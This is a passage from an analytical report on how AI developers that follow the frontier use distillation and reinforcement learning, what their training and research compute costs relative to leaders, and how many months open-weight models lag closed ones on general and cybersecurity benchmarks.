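
A teacher that is very far ahead may be hard to learn from, so paying for the leader's newest model does not guarantee the best student. This probably matters more to developers of small models than to a large company just behind the frontier.

### Agents and unfamiliar situations

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running programs and reading the results. Agents should be harder to distil than models that answer single questions, because each action changes the situation for the next one.

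In most of the recent experiments, a teacher's examples gave the model a good start and RL then improved it further. In *ASTRA* (2026), models with 14 and 32 billion parameters first learned to use software tools from recorded examples. RL then improved them substantially, and the RL-trained versions consistently did best.

*EnvFactory* (2026) tested RL without first training on the examples. A 4-billion-parameter model improved from 33.5 to 41.4 on one test of multi-turn tool use, but an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 32.3 to 29.1 on another test. RL alone produced smaller and less stable gains than training on examples followed by RL.

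*Guava* (2026) distilled leading models into a 4-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm. The paper deliberately made the robot's grip slip in some of the teacher's examples so that the student could see how to recover. It still added reinforcement learning, because on longer tasks the student may reach situations that none of the examples cover.

*A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL* (2026), a study of agents for advertising, uses two formulas to explain why training on a teacher's examples and RL complement each other. Training on examples pulls the student towards what the teacher does, so it cannot reward a successful approach that the teacher never showed. The usual form of RL, which keeps the model close to its starting point, multiplies the probability of each course of action by exp(R/β), where R is its reward and β controls how far the model may move, and then rescales the probabilities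 to add up to 1.

Suppose that after distillation a student follows the teacher's usual approach 90 per cent of the time, with a reward of 0, and a better approach 10 per cent of the time, with a reward of 1. If β is 0.25, RL makes the better approach about 55 times as likely relative to the other, and its share rises from 10 to 86 per cent. If the better approach had started with a probability of 0, multiplying by 55 would have left it at 0. RL can make a rare success common, but it needs some successes to start from, and a teacher's examples are a cheap source of them.

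Student models trained on fixed examples may also perform poorly when conditions change. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) tested agents after altering the names or descriptions of their tools. Agents trained on examples picked the wrong tool much more often, and longer training made the problem worse. RL-trained agents also lost accuracy, but less. The study's explanation is that examples teach a model to associate a tool's name with a use, while the penalties in RL force it to read what the tool does.

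A distilled agent could therefore match the leader's agent on a public test but do worse with a customer's software. If so, test scores understate how far followers trail the leader in practice.

### How much computing distillation saves

Epoch AI estimates that distillation lets a follower nearly match the leader's broad abilities with several times less computing, and that the reduction can be much larger for narrow abilities. Part of the evidence comes from models that DeepSeek trained on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI estimates that these models needed several times less pretraining than models trained without a teacher to reach the same GPQA score, and at least 100 times less to reach the same MATH score.

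The saving is larger on the mathematics test than on the science test partly because about half of DeepSeek's examples were mathematics problems and only about 1 per cent were science questions.

Epoch AI relies on two other cases for broad abilities. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other methods, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction as an upper bound on distillation's effect. The other case is OpenAI's mini models, which may have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from. People who compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56 per cent of the time.

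This evidence is thin, as Epoch AI itself says. Epoch guesses the size of the mini models from how fast they run. OpenAI was also copying its own models, with access that no competitor has. A follower needs to know the total compute required, but one of these cases measures only tokens and the other only parameters. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so a model with a quarter of the parameters saves three quarters of the compute only if it trains on the same number of tokens. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the mini models did.

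The search model from the section on economic theory can roughly estimate how much such a saving would help a follower that already has the leader's method. If distillation made the final run four times cheaper, the imitation cost ratio would fall from 0.07 to 0.03. With a final run of $500 million, the ratio would fall from 0.39 to 0.10. Both calculations leave out what the follower pays for the teacher's answers and assume the saving applies to the whole run.

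The amount of text required is not a serious obstacle. DeepSeek's distilled models needed about 4 billion tokens, far fewer than some companies are said to have taken from American models. But Epoch AI doubts that distillation saves enough to make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power. It also expects followers to keep building their own RL tasks and doing large RL runs, because models seem to need trial and error to reason well in many different settings. DeepSeek also thought RL would have substantially improved its distilled models, but left that work to others.

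### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Once a student model copies its teacher perfectly, more copying can't improve it. The student can still become better than its teacher, usually because the developer adds something to the teacher's answers.

The simplest addition is to select which of the teacher's outputs to train on. R1 solved 79.8 per cent of AIME problems with one attempt at each. Its most common answer over many attempts was right on 86.7 per cent of the problems, and at least one of 64 attempts was right on 90 per cent. A follower that can check answers could train a student on only the correct attempts, which would be better examples than the teacher typically produces.

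A follower can also combine teachers. Hinton and colleagues trained ten copies of a speech-recognition model from different random starting points. A single copy classified 58.9 per cent of short sound segments correctly, and averaging the predictions of all ten raised this to 61.1 per cent. A student the same size as one copy, trained to match that average, reached 60.8 per cent. A company with access to several leaders' models could try something similar with their answers.

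Sometimes a student outperforms its teacher without either of these. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), the teacher solved 20.5 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. Students of the same design and size started at 14.4 per cent and did better than the teacher after distillation. Busbridge and colleagues also saw some students outperform their teachers. According to *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), methods that combine the teacher's grades with a reward for success can also produce students that do better than their teachers.

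Most of these experiments used weak teachers or narrow tests. DeepSeek concluded that progress beyond existing abilities may still require stronger pretrained models and more RL. A leader can also use all of these methods on its own outputs, and it has full access to its models' probabilities and to its unreleased models. So a follower might surpass the model it learned from and still be behind the company that made it.

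## What leaders and followers spend

Distillation can make the final training run cheaper, but final runs are a small part of what developers spend on research. The best evidence comes from two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared these disclosures with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI. They estimated how much of each company's R&D compute went to the final runs of released models. R&D compute here includes experiments and final runs, but not serving customers.

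| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Other R&D compute per dollar of final run | $9.40 | $3.40 | $7.10 |

The last two rows follow from the two above them. For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI spent only about $3 on trials for each dollar it spent on the final run.

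### How reliable the shares are

Companies do not usually publish the cost of a final run, so Denain and Wu calculated it from the number of arithmetic operations:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. At 25 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^24 operations on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market, takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu allowed utilisation to range from 15 to 35 per cent and the hourly price from $1.50 to $3. Going from 35 per cent and $1.50 to 15 per cent and $3 raises the cost nearly fivefold. For RL, the article gives utilisation as 5 to 20 per cent in the text but 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. The lower range would make the same RL run about three times as expensive.

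OpenAI's total is less certain than the two Chinese ones, because it comes from documents that investors saw in September 2024, before the year was over. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it put research spending in 2024 at $2 billion. If the company spread the cost over three years, the total rises to $6 billion and the share spent on final runs falls to 8 per cent.

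Most of the $480 million is for one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million. The extremes, which are both unlikely, are $130 million with every range at its low end and $1.2 billion with every range at its high end. The higher figure would raise the share of final runs to about 26 per cent.

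The Chinese totals may be too low. Z.ai's covers only the fees it paid to outside computing providers, so the true share it spent on final runs is probably below 12.3 per cent. For MiniMax, Epoch AI elsewhere gives a total of $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu give for twelve months. If the nine-month figure is right, MiniMax's share is also too high.

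Final runs also use chips more efficiently than experiments, which lose time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If OpenAI's experiments achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for 9.6 per cent of the spending but 17.5 per cent of the arithmetic. The share of spending is still the right measure for a cost ratio.

These doubts are large enough to change the order of the three companies, but not the main finding that final runs took a minority of the spending at each.

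### The most that knowledge can save

A follower that knew everything OpenAI learned in 2024 and repeated only its final runs, at the same prices, would spend $480 million compared with OpenAI's $5 billion, a ratio of about 0.1. In the search model, this follower pays only for the final run (F), so knowing more would not lower its spending any further.

The tenfold saving is probably too high, because some of OpenAI's experiments in 2024 were for models it had not yet trained. Epoch AI put the company's R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and projected about $9 billion for 2025, or 1.8 times as much. If the experiments for each model take place a year before its final run, and each model costs 1.8 times as much as the last, then in any one year the company pays for the final run of one model and the experiments for a larger one. A 9.6 per cent share of yearly spending would then correspond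 to about 16 per cent for each model, and the greatest possible saving would be about sixfold. Denain and Wu allowed a quarter of a year between spending and release, but a full cycle of experiments may take longer.

### Why followers still run experiments

MiniMax spent 23 per cent of its R&D compute on final training runs, and Z.ai spent 12 per cent. A follower that skipped the experiments would spend nearly all its R&D compute on final runs.

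If a leader and a follower carry out the same final run at the same price, these shares give the follower's total cost as a fraction of the leader's, which is the leader's share divided by the follower's. That fraction is 9.6/22.6, or 0.42, for MiniMax and 9.6/12.3, or 0.78, for Z.ai. By this estimate, following saved MiniMax more than half of the cost and Z.ai about a fifth. Epoch AI concludes from the same spending that spillovers have not been enough to remove the cost of experiments.

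MiniMax's figure depends heavily on video. Denain and Wu estimate that its video model Hailuo 02 cost $18 million to train (range $5 million to $51 million). Without the Hailuo models, the share of final runs falls to 12.2 per cent (range 6.4 to 23.5), about the same as Z.ai's. That calculation excludes the final video runs but still includes the video experiments. If a third of MiniMax's research was on video, in line with Hailuo's share of its revenue, the corrected figure is about 18 per cent and the cost ratio is 0.53. Video may therefore explain why MiniMax's share was higher than Z.ai's, but not why it was so far below 100 per cent.

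Some of the remaining experiments were probably necessary, because a method that works on one company's data and machines may need many trials on another's. Failed attempts, such as the two approaches to reasoning that DeepSeek abandoned before R1, count as experiments too.

But followers also do research they do not need for copying. Imagine a company with $100 million for R&D compute that can copy last year's leading model with $10 million of trials and a $20 million final run. If it spends the other $70 million looking for something new, final runs make up 20 per cent of its spending, close to MiniMax's share, even though copying cost only $30 million. The accounts record what a company chose to spend, which may be far more than copying required. The ratios of 0.42 and 0.78 are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

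### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known figure for what a follower spends is $5.576 million, which DeepSeek gave in December 2024 for training V3, the model on which it built R1. In its technical report, DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours on H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer documents took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The total comes to about 57 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips.

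The figure is believable for what it covers. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Assuming 25 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, Denain and Wu's formula gives $7.4 million with the chip's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic and $4.8 million with the speed they use for 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek used for much of the work.

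DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, data and the purchase of the chips, which would have cost about $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each. Counting rent instead of the purchase price is reasonable for one run, because the chips can later train other models. The figure also leaves out the cost of developing the internal reasoning model that supplied examples for V3's post-training.

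DeepSeek paid nothing for text from other companies' models. It later acknowledged that web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not included them deliberately. Nobody has estimated how much those answers improved V3.

Critics compared the $5.6 million with DeepSeek's total resources. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that the company's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, wrote that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American laboratories. These comparisons show that $5.6 million alone would not have been enough to build V3, but the $1.6 billion overstates the model's cost because servers last for years and also support research, other models and service to customers.

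Defenders of the figure reply that DeepSeek was open about what it had left out, and that other developers' training costs often cover only the final run too. They also credit V3's design, which uses only about one in eighteen of its 671 billion parameters for any given token. Both points are fair, but it was misleading to compare the figure with American companies' whole budgets.

MiniMax's and Z.ai's accounts give a rough idea of V3's full cost. If the final run took between 12.3 and 22.6 per cent of the R&D compute behind the model, that compute cost $25 million to $46 million. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of spending, MiniMax spent 34 cents on staff for every dollar of R&D compute, and Z.ai spent 39 cents. Adding staff at those rates brings the total to between $33 million and $63 million, or six to eleven times the headline figure. DeepSeek may have spent more or less than these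 ratios imply, so the estimate only indicates the scale.

### What would have become cheaper anyway

Some of V3's low cost came from a general fall in the cost of AI, not from imitation. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. For instance, scoring 75 per cent on a test of graduate-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

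The cost of using a model can fall faster than the cost of making one. A developer can train a small model for much longer than usual, which raises the training cost but lowers the cost per question. Prices also fall when competition reduces profit margins. Estimating a follower's costs therefore requires an estimate of its training costs.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a fixed level halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold fall each year. Their range of five to fourteen months implies a yearly fall of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. Chips also deliver roughly a third more computing per dollar each year. Together, these trends make training to a fixed level nearly four times cheaper each year, with a range from about 2.4 to 7. Amodei's guess in January 2025 was also about fourfold.

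Suppose a leader spends $100 million on a final run, and a follower reaches the same level a year later for $20 million. The raw ratio is 0.2. If general progress cut costs fourfold over that year, a developer without the leader's example would pay $25 million, so the example saved the follower a fifth. If costs fell 2.4-fold, that developer would pay $42 million, and the example saved about half. If they fell sevenfold, it would pay about $14 million, so the follower overspent. Using the 13-fold figure by mistake would lower the expected cost to $7.7 million and make the follower look very wasteful.

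The same calculation makes V3 look less remarkable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, which gives V3 a raw ratio of less than 0.06. But OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, more than two years before V3. If costs fall fourfold each year, $100 million shrinks to about $4.4 million over that time, so general progress would account for roughly the cost of V3's final run. However, V3 was a better model than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek did save something beyond that.

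GPT-4o is closer to V3 in release date and ability. Epoch AI estimates that its training took between 1 and 5 × 10^25 operations, which is 3 to 15 times as many as V3's. GPT-4o came out seven months earlier, and at Ho and colleagues' rate, general progress over that time accounts for a factor of about 1.8. The remaining factor of roughly 1.7 to 8 includes what DeepSeek learned from others, its own inventions, and the difference in scope, since GPT-4o also handles images and sound while V3 handles only text. So DeepSeek probably did use less compute than the trend predicts, but imitation is only one of several explanations.

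### Sharing costs among open developers

A follower can also save by learning from other followers. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in *How open model ecosystems compound* (2026) that this gives Chinese developers a cost advantage. Most of them release their models openly with detailed technical reports, so once one company has tested an idea, the others need to spend less on testing it. Lambert estimates that about 80 per cent of computing goes on research rather than the final model, with a wide margin of error. He bases this partly on Epoch AI's work and partly on the American institute Ai2's record of how it developed Olmo 3.

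A developer working alone might spend $80 million on experiments and $20 million on the final run. If four such developers split the experiments and share every result, each pays $40 million instead of $100 million. If only half of the experiments are useful to the others, each pays $70 million. In that second case, adding more developers cannot bring the cost below $60 million each, because every developer still has to pay for the other half of its experiments and its own final run.

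Lambert's account suggests that the saving is closer to the second case. A company building a leading model has to fit together its own hardware, data and software while all of them are changing. This is also why Chinese developers have not settled on a single shared base model. Companies often build better private versions of open tools. According to Lambert, no fully open recipe exists for large-scale RL on models that, like V3, use only some of their parameters at a time. Closed developers can read the technical reports too, but they gain less because they are usually months ahead.

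If the four developers shared their research perfectly, each would spend half its R&D compute on the final run. If they shared half their experiments, each would spend 29 per cent. MiniMax and Z.ai both release open models, yet both spent less than 29 per cent. Either they shared little, or they used the savings for more research. Some of their spending also came before R1's release in January 2025, which led several Chinese companies to publish their models. Accounts for 2026 would therefore be a better test of Lambert's argument.

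### Newer accounts

American developers now spend far more than in 2024. Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year. Most of this went to R&D, and Anthropic estimates that less than a third went to serving customers. Anthropic therefore spent at least $4.5 billion on R&D compute in six months, nearly as much as OpenAI spent on it in all of 2024.

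Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to the investment research firm Sacra. The increase in spending did not buy proportionally more computing, because about $5 billion went to short-term capacity at higher prices. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year.

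OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The figures come from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron made public. OpenAI has since committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple its 2025 budget.

These totals do not separate experiments from final runs, so they cannot be used to update the 9.6 per cent figure. If the leader's budget quadruples every year, a follower that wants to stay one year behind has to quadruple its own, however cheaply it copies. The Chinese followers have much less revenue to pay for this. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that in October 2026 the six leading Chinese companies together earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. On average, each of the six therefore earned about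 a thirtieth as much as each of the two American companies.

### A range for the cost ratio

A competent follower probably pays 20% to 60% of what the same capability would cost at the same date without the leader's example. This estimate covers computing for the whole research programme and assumes that the follower does its own final training run without distillation.

The lower end starts from the sixfold saving, a ratio of about 0.16, and adds a quarter of the final run's cost to cover trials, which brings it to 0.2. The upper end is 0.6, the midpoint between the ratios for MiniMax (0.42) and Z.ai (0.78). Since both companies probably did research that copying did not require, the true ratio is more likely to be in the lower half of the range.

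The range is four times lower, at 0.05 to 0.15, when measured against what the leader paid a year earlier, because costs fell generally over that year. Much of the apparent saving from following comes from this delay.

The range is based on three companies, uncertain estimates of their final runs, and the assumption that leaders and followers train similar kinds of models. It also excludes staff costs, which may differ relative to computing costs between leaders and followers. The ratio for Meta's replication of GPT-3 was 0.86 after a similar correction for time, which suggests that the ratio is higher when there are few failed directions to skip. A newcomer without a research group would also pay more. Distillation could bring the ratio below 0.2.

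On these figures, repeating OpenAI's whole 2024 programme a year later would cost $250 million to $750 million. MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai spent $216 million, but neither tried to match everything OpenAI made. Their budgets are consistent with either a ratio near the bottom of the range or a higher ratio for a narrower set of capabilities, and we cannot tell which from the accounts.

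## How far behind followers remain

Followers spend far less than leaders, but the best of them stay within months of the frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. Other estimates range from two to ten months, mostly because analysts use different tests and count from different dates.

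Nearly all of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, because anyone can test an open-weight model and most of the companies that release the best ones are followers. This is an imperfect way to compare followers with leaders, because some followers keep their weights private and a company that publishes weights may keep a better model for itself.

### From scores to months

Raschka used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach that level, had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open-weight model had scored higher than Kimi, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

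A lag calculated this way rises by a day every day, then drops when a follower releases something better. A company that releases a model every three months, each two months behind at release, is three and a half months behind on average, so the lag at release makes followers look closer than they usually are. Raschka's figures for the lag at release show no clear trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, which came out on 1 December 2026.

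R1's lag depends heavily on the test. On this index the lag was 130 days, the time between OpenAI's release of a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the release of R1, so the preview had already reached R1's level. On the AIME mathematics problems, R1 matched the full version of o1, which OpenAI released that December, and the lag was 34 days.

Kimi K3.1 Pro did better on another Artificial Analysis index. It scored 55, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

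Even on a single index, the scores are uncertain. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one number. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. A score at the bottom of that range would put the model behind GPT-5, which was then more than eight months old, while one at the top would put it ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released the month before. The lag is probably less uncertain than this suggests, because the ranges for other models are skewed in the same direction and some of the error should cancel when models are compared.

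### Why the estimates differ

Open-weight models lagged by an average of three months on the ECI in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. They were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

Old tests can hide a lag because models already score near the maximum. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 per cent on a set of advanced school mathematics problems. Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview scored 95.0, so that test alone shows no lag. SemiAnalysis deals with this problem by comparing models within eras and setting the best result in each era to 100.

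Across all its tests, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cybersecurity, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on short cybersecurity tasks. On simulated attacks against whole networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

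In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, estimated the lag using GLM-5.3, the next model from Z.ai.

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 months by 3 December |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
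| CAISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that it was no longer safe to assume Chinese models were six months behind in cybersecurity. They relied on an analysis by Anthropic. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Barry's estimate also rests on GLM-5.3, although the committees' conclusion seems to contradict it.

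Most of the apparent disagreement comes from counting between different dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 (157, March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April). Counting from those months to October gives a lag of six to seven months, whereas Anthropic counted from April to September. The rest of the disagreement is about how good GLM-5.3 is. Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, compared it with Mythos Preview on one ability, while Mythos Preview was five points ahead on Epoch AI's broader index. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

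The committees are right that nobody should count on a six-month margin, but the margin was never fixed at six months. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, and its estimate of four to seven months predates GLM-5.3.

### Tests that followers have not seen

Followers appear closer on public tests than on private ones. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. Followers' training probably favors the public tests, either on purpose or because the questions have spread across the web.

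CAISI's results give some support to this. Its unpublished PortBench test asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, and the score is the share of hidden checks that the new program passes. SWE-bench Verified is a public test of fixing problems in existing software. The scores, in per cent, were:

| | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (unpublished) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
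| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

Odds (the success rate divided by the failure rate) are easier to compare between an easy test and a hard one than differences in percentage points. GPT-5.5's odds were 5 times GLM-5.2's on the unpublished test but only 1.4 times on the public one. Mythos Preview's odds were 5.6 times GLM-5.2's on the unpublished test and 2.8 times on the public one. But Opus 4.8's odds were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both. If GLM-5.2 owed its public score to special preparation, its gap with Opus 4.8 should also have grown on the unpublished test, unless Opus 4.8 had the same kind of preparation. Because the two tests measure different skills, they can't establish whether special preparation explains GLM-5.2's public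 score.

Private tests are also often longer and less like school exams, which may matter as much as their secrecy. AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it was released. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and says its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly.

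Open models also trail the leaders in other tests of long tasks. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but it was still behind the leaders. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as data analysis and graphic design, open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks. For unfamiliar or lengthy work, six to ten months is probably a better estimate of the lag than the three or four months that general indexes give.

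### Models that leaders have not released

Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If a leader waits three months before releasing a model and a follower waits one month, a measured lag of three months means a true lag of five.

Known release delays vary a lot. Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon 13 days before its public release, and Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days before publishing the weights. Delays this similar roughly cancel when release dates are compared. Mythos Preview is a more serious case, because Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but restricted it to selected cybersecurity defenders. In July, CAISI reported that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent on a test of building attacks from known software flaws, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Opus 4.8. An analyst who counted only publicly available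 models would have missed an ability that Anthropic had held for more than two months.

These cases cover only models that companies had announced. Nobody outside the companies knows how long they use their best models before announcing them, so the true lag could be a few weeks or several months longer than the published figures.

### Copying or a steady compute gap

A steady lag could mean that copying lets followers improve as fast as the leader, as in Gan's model, or that everyone is improving at about the same rate and followers are behind because they have fewer chips.

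Epoch AI gives more weight to chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A company with few chips has more reason to try risky ideas that might save computing, and it spends less on each attempt. But richer companies can run more experiments, pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, and copy the methods their poorer rivals publish. Epoch AI thinks distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it. It suggests, with little confidence, that the capability gap has stayed steady because the compute gap has.

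To estimate roughly how much copying might contribute, suppose the leader's computing power grows fourfold a year, like Anthropic's spending, and methods that everyone can use make computing 2.8 times as productive each year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. Together these multiply a developer's effective computing by 11.2 a year. A follower that always has a tenth of the leader's chips, and no help beyond those shared methods, would be ln 10 / ln 11.2 years behind, or about eleven months.

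A lag of three to six months corresponds to a 1.8-fold to 3.3-fold gap in effective computing. Followers therefore perform as if they had three to five and a half times the computing they own. This fits Epoch AI's guess about distillation, although followers' own inventions could have the same effect. If the nine-month lag on private tests is correct, the multiple falls to 1.6.

Epoch AI's data also contain evidence that a follower can close more of the gap. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about an eleventh of the estimate for GPT-5. The model came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the ECI, against GPT-5's 150.0. General progress over those months accounts for a factor of about 1.6 in the elevenfold compute difference. The remaining factor of about seven reflects copying, Moonshot's own ideas and the small difference in scores. Epoch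 AI calls its GPT-5 compute estimate speculative, and neither compute estimate includes experiments.

In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert finds it surprising that closed models did not pull further ahead, given how much more computing power their developers had. He adds that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, so part of the larger lead he expected may be in work that the tests do not cover. He expects closed developers to gain an advantage that is harder to copy, possibly by training models directly on feedback from their users.

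Both causes are probably at work, but they lead to different forecasts. If chips matter most, followers should fall further behind as the leaders' new data centres open. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening. If copying matters most, followers should fall further behind when leaders stop selling their best models, even if neither side's number of chips changes.

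### The same lag can mean a larger gap

If the leader improves at a steady rate, the gap in points equals that rate multiplied by the lag. Epoch AI reports that the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so a four-month lag should mean a gap of about 5 points, but the average gap it reports is 8. The frontier may have moved faster than its long-run trend in early 2026, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a three-month lag and a 7-point gap has the same mismatch. The average lag and the average gap may not come from exactly the same comparisons.

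If a measure such as effective computing grows by a factor of G each year and the follower is L years behind, the leader has G^L times as much as the follower. A six-month lag is therefore a gap of about 3 times when growth is tenfold a year, and about 300 times when it is a hundred-thousandfold a year. At the faster rate, the follower would have to cut its lag to about five weeks to keep the gap at 3 times.

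This is central to the dispute over whether a leader could pull away from its followers by using AI to do AI research. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that companies with more chips can run more copies of the best models on their own research. It thought the benefit was noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected it to become decisive within a few years. The capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed the same. If a follower needed three months for its own training run, that delay alone would leave it behind by a factor of 1.8 at the slower of the rates above and 18 at the faster.

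The opposing argument is that faster progress also gives followers more to copy. Followers can also automate their own research and, as Whitfill pointed out, use the leader's released models to do it. In the earlier example based on Gan's model, the leader gained 10 points a year, the follower gained 2 from its own research, and the gap settled at 8. If the leader speeds up to 100 points a year and nothing else changes, the gap settles at 98 points, about twelve times as large. The lag grows much less, from just under ten months to just under twelve.

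The leader would also pull away only temporarily if its progress slowed again, perhaps because it had used up the easier improvements. Once the leader in the example went back to gaining 10 points a year, copying would reduce the gap from 98 points to about 41 after one year and 20 after two. The smaller gap helps the follower only if the leader has not already used its lead to gain something permanent.

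Much depends on whether copying can keep speeding up as the gap widens. In the example, the follower has to absorb 98 points a year, compared with 8 before. If its chips and staff limit it to 50, it falls another 48 points behind every year. If the leader also kept its best models to itself, and this made copying half as effective, the gap would settle at 196 points, a lag of nearly two years, provided the follower had enough chips and staff to keep pace. So followers can probably stay close to a leader that sells its best model as it speeds up, but the leader has a much better chance of pulling away if it keeps that model private.

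### Whether followers use up a pause

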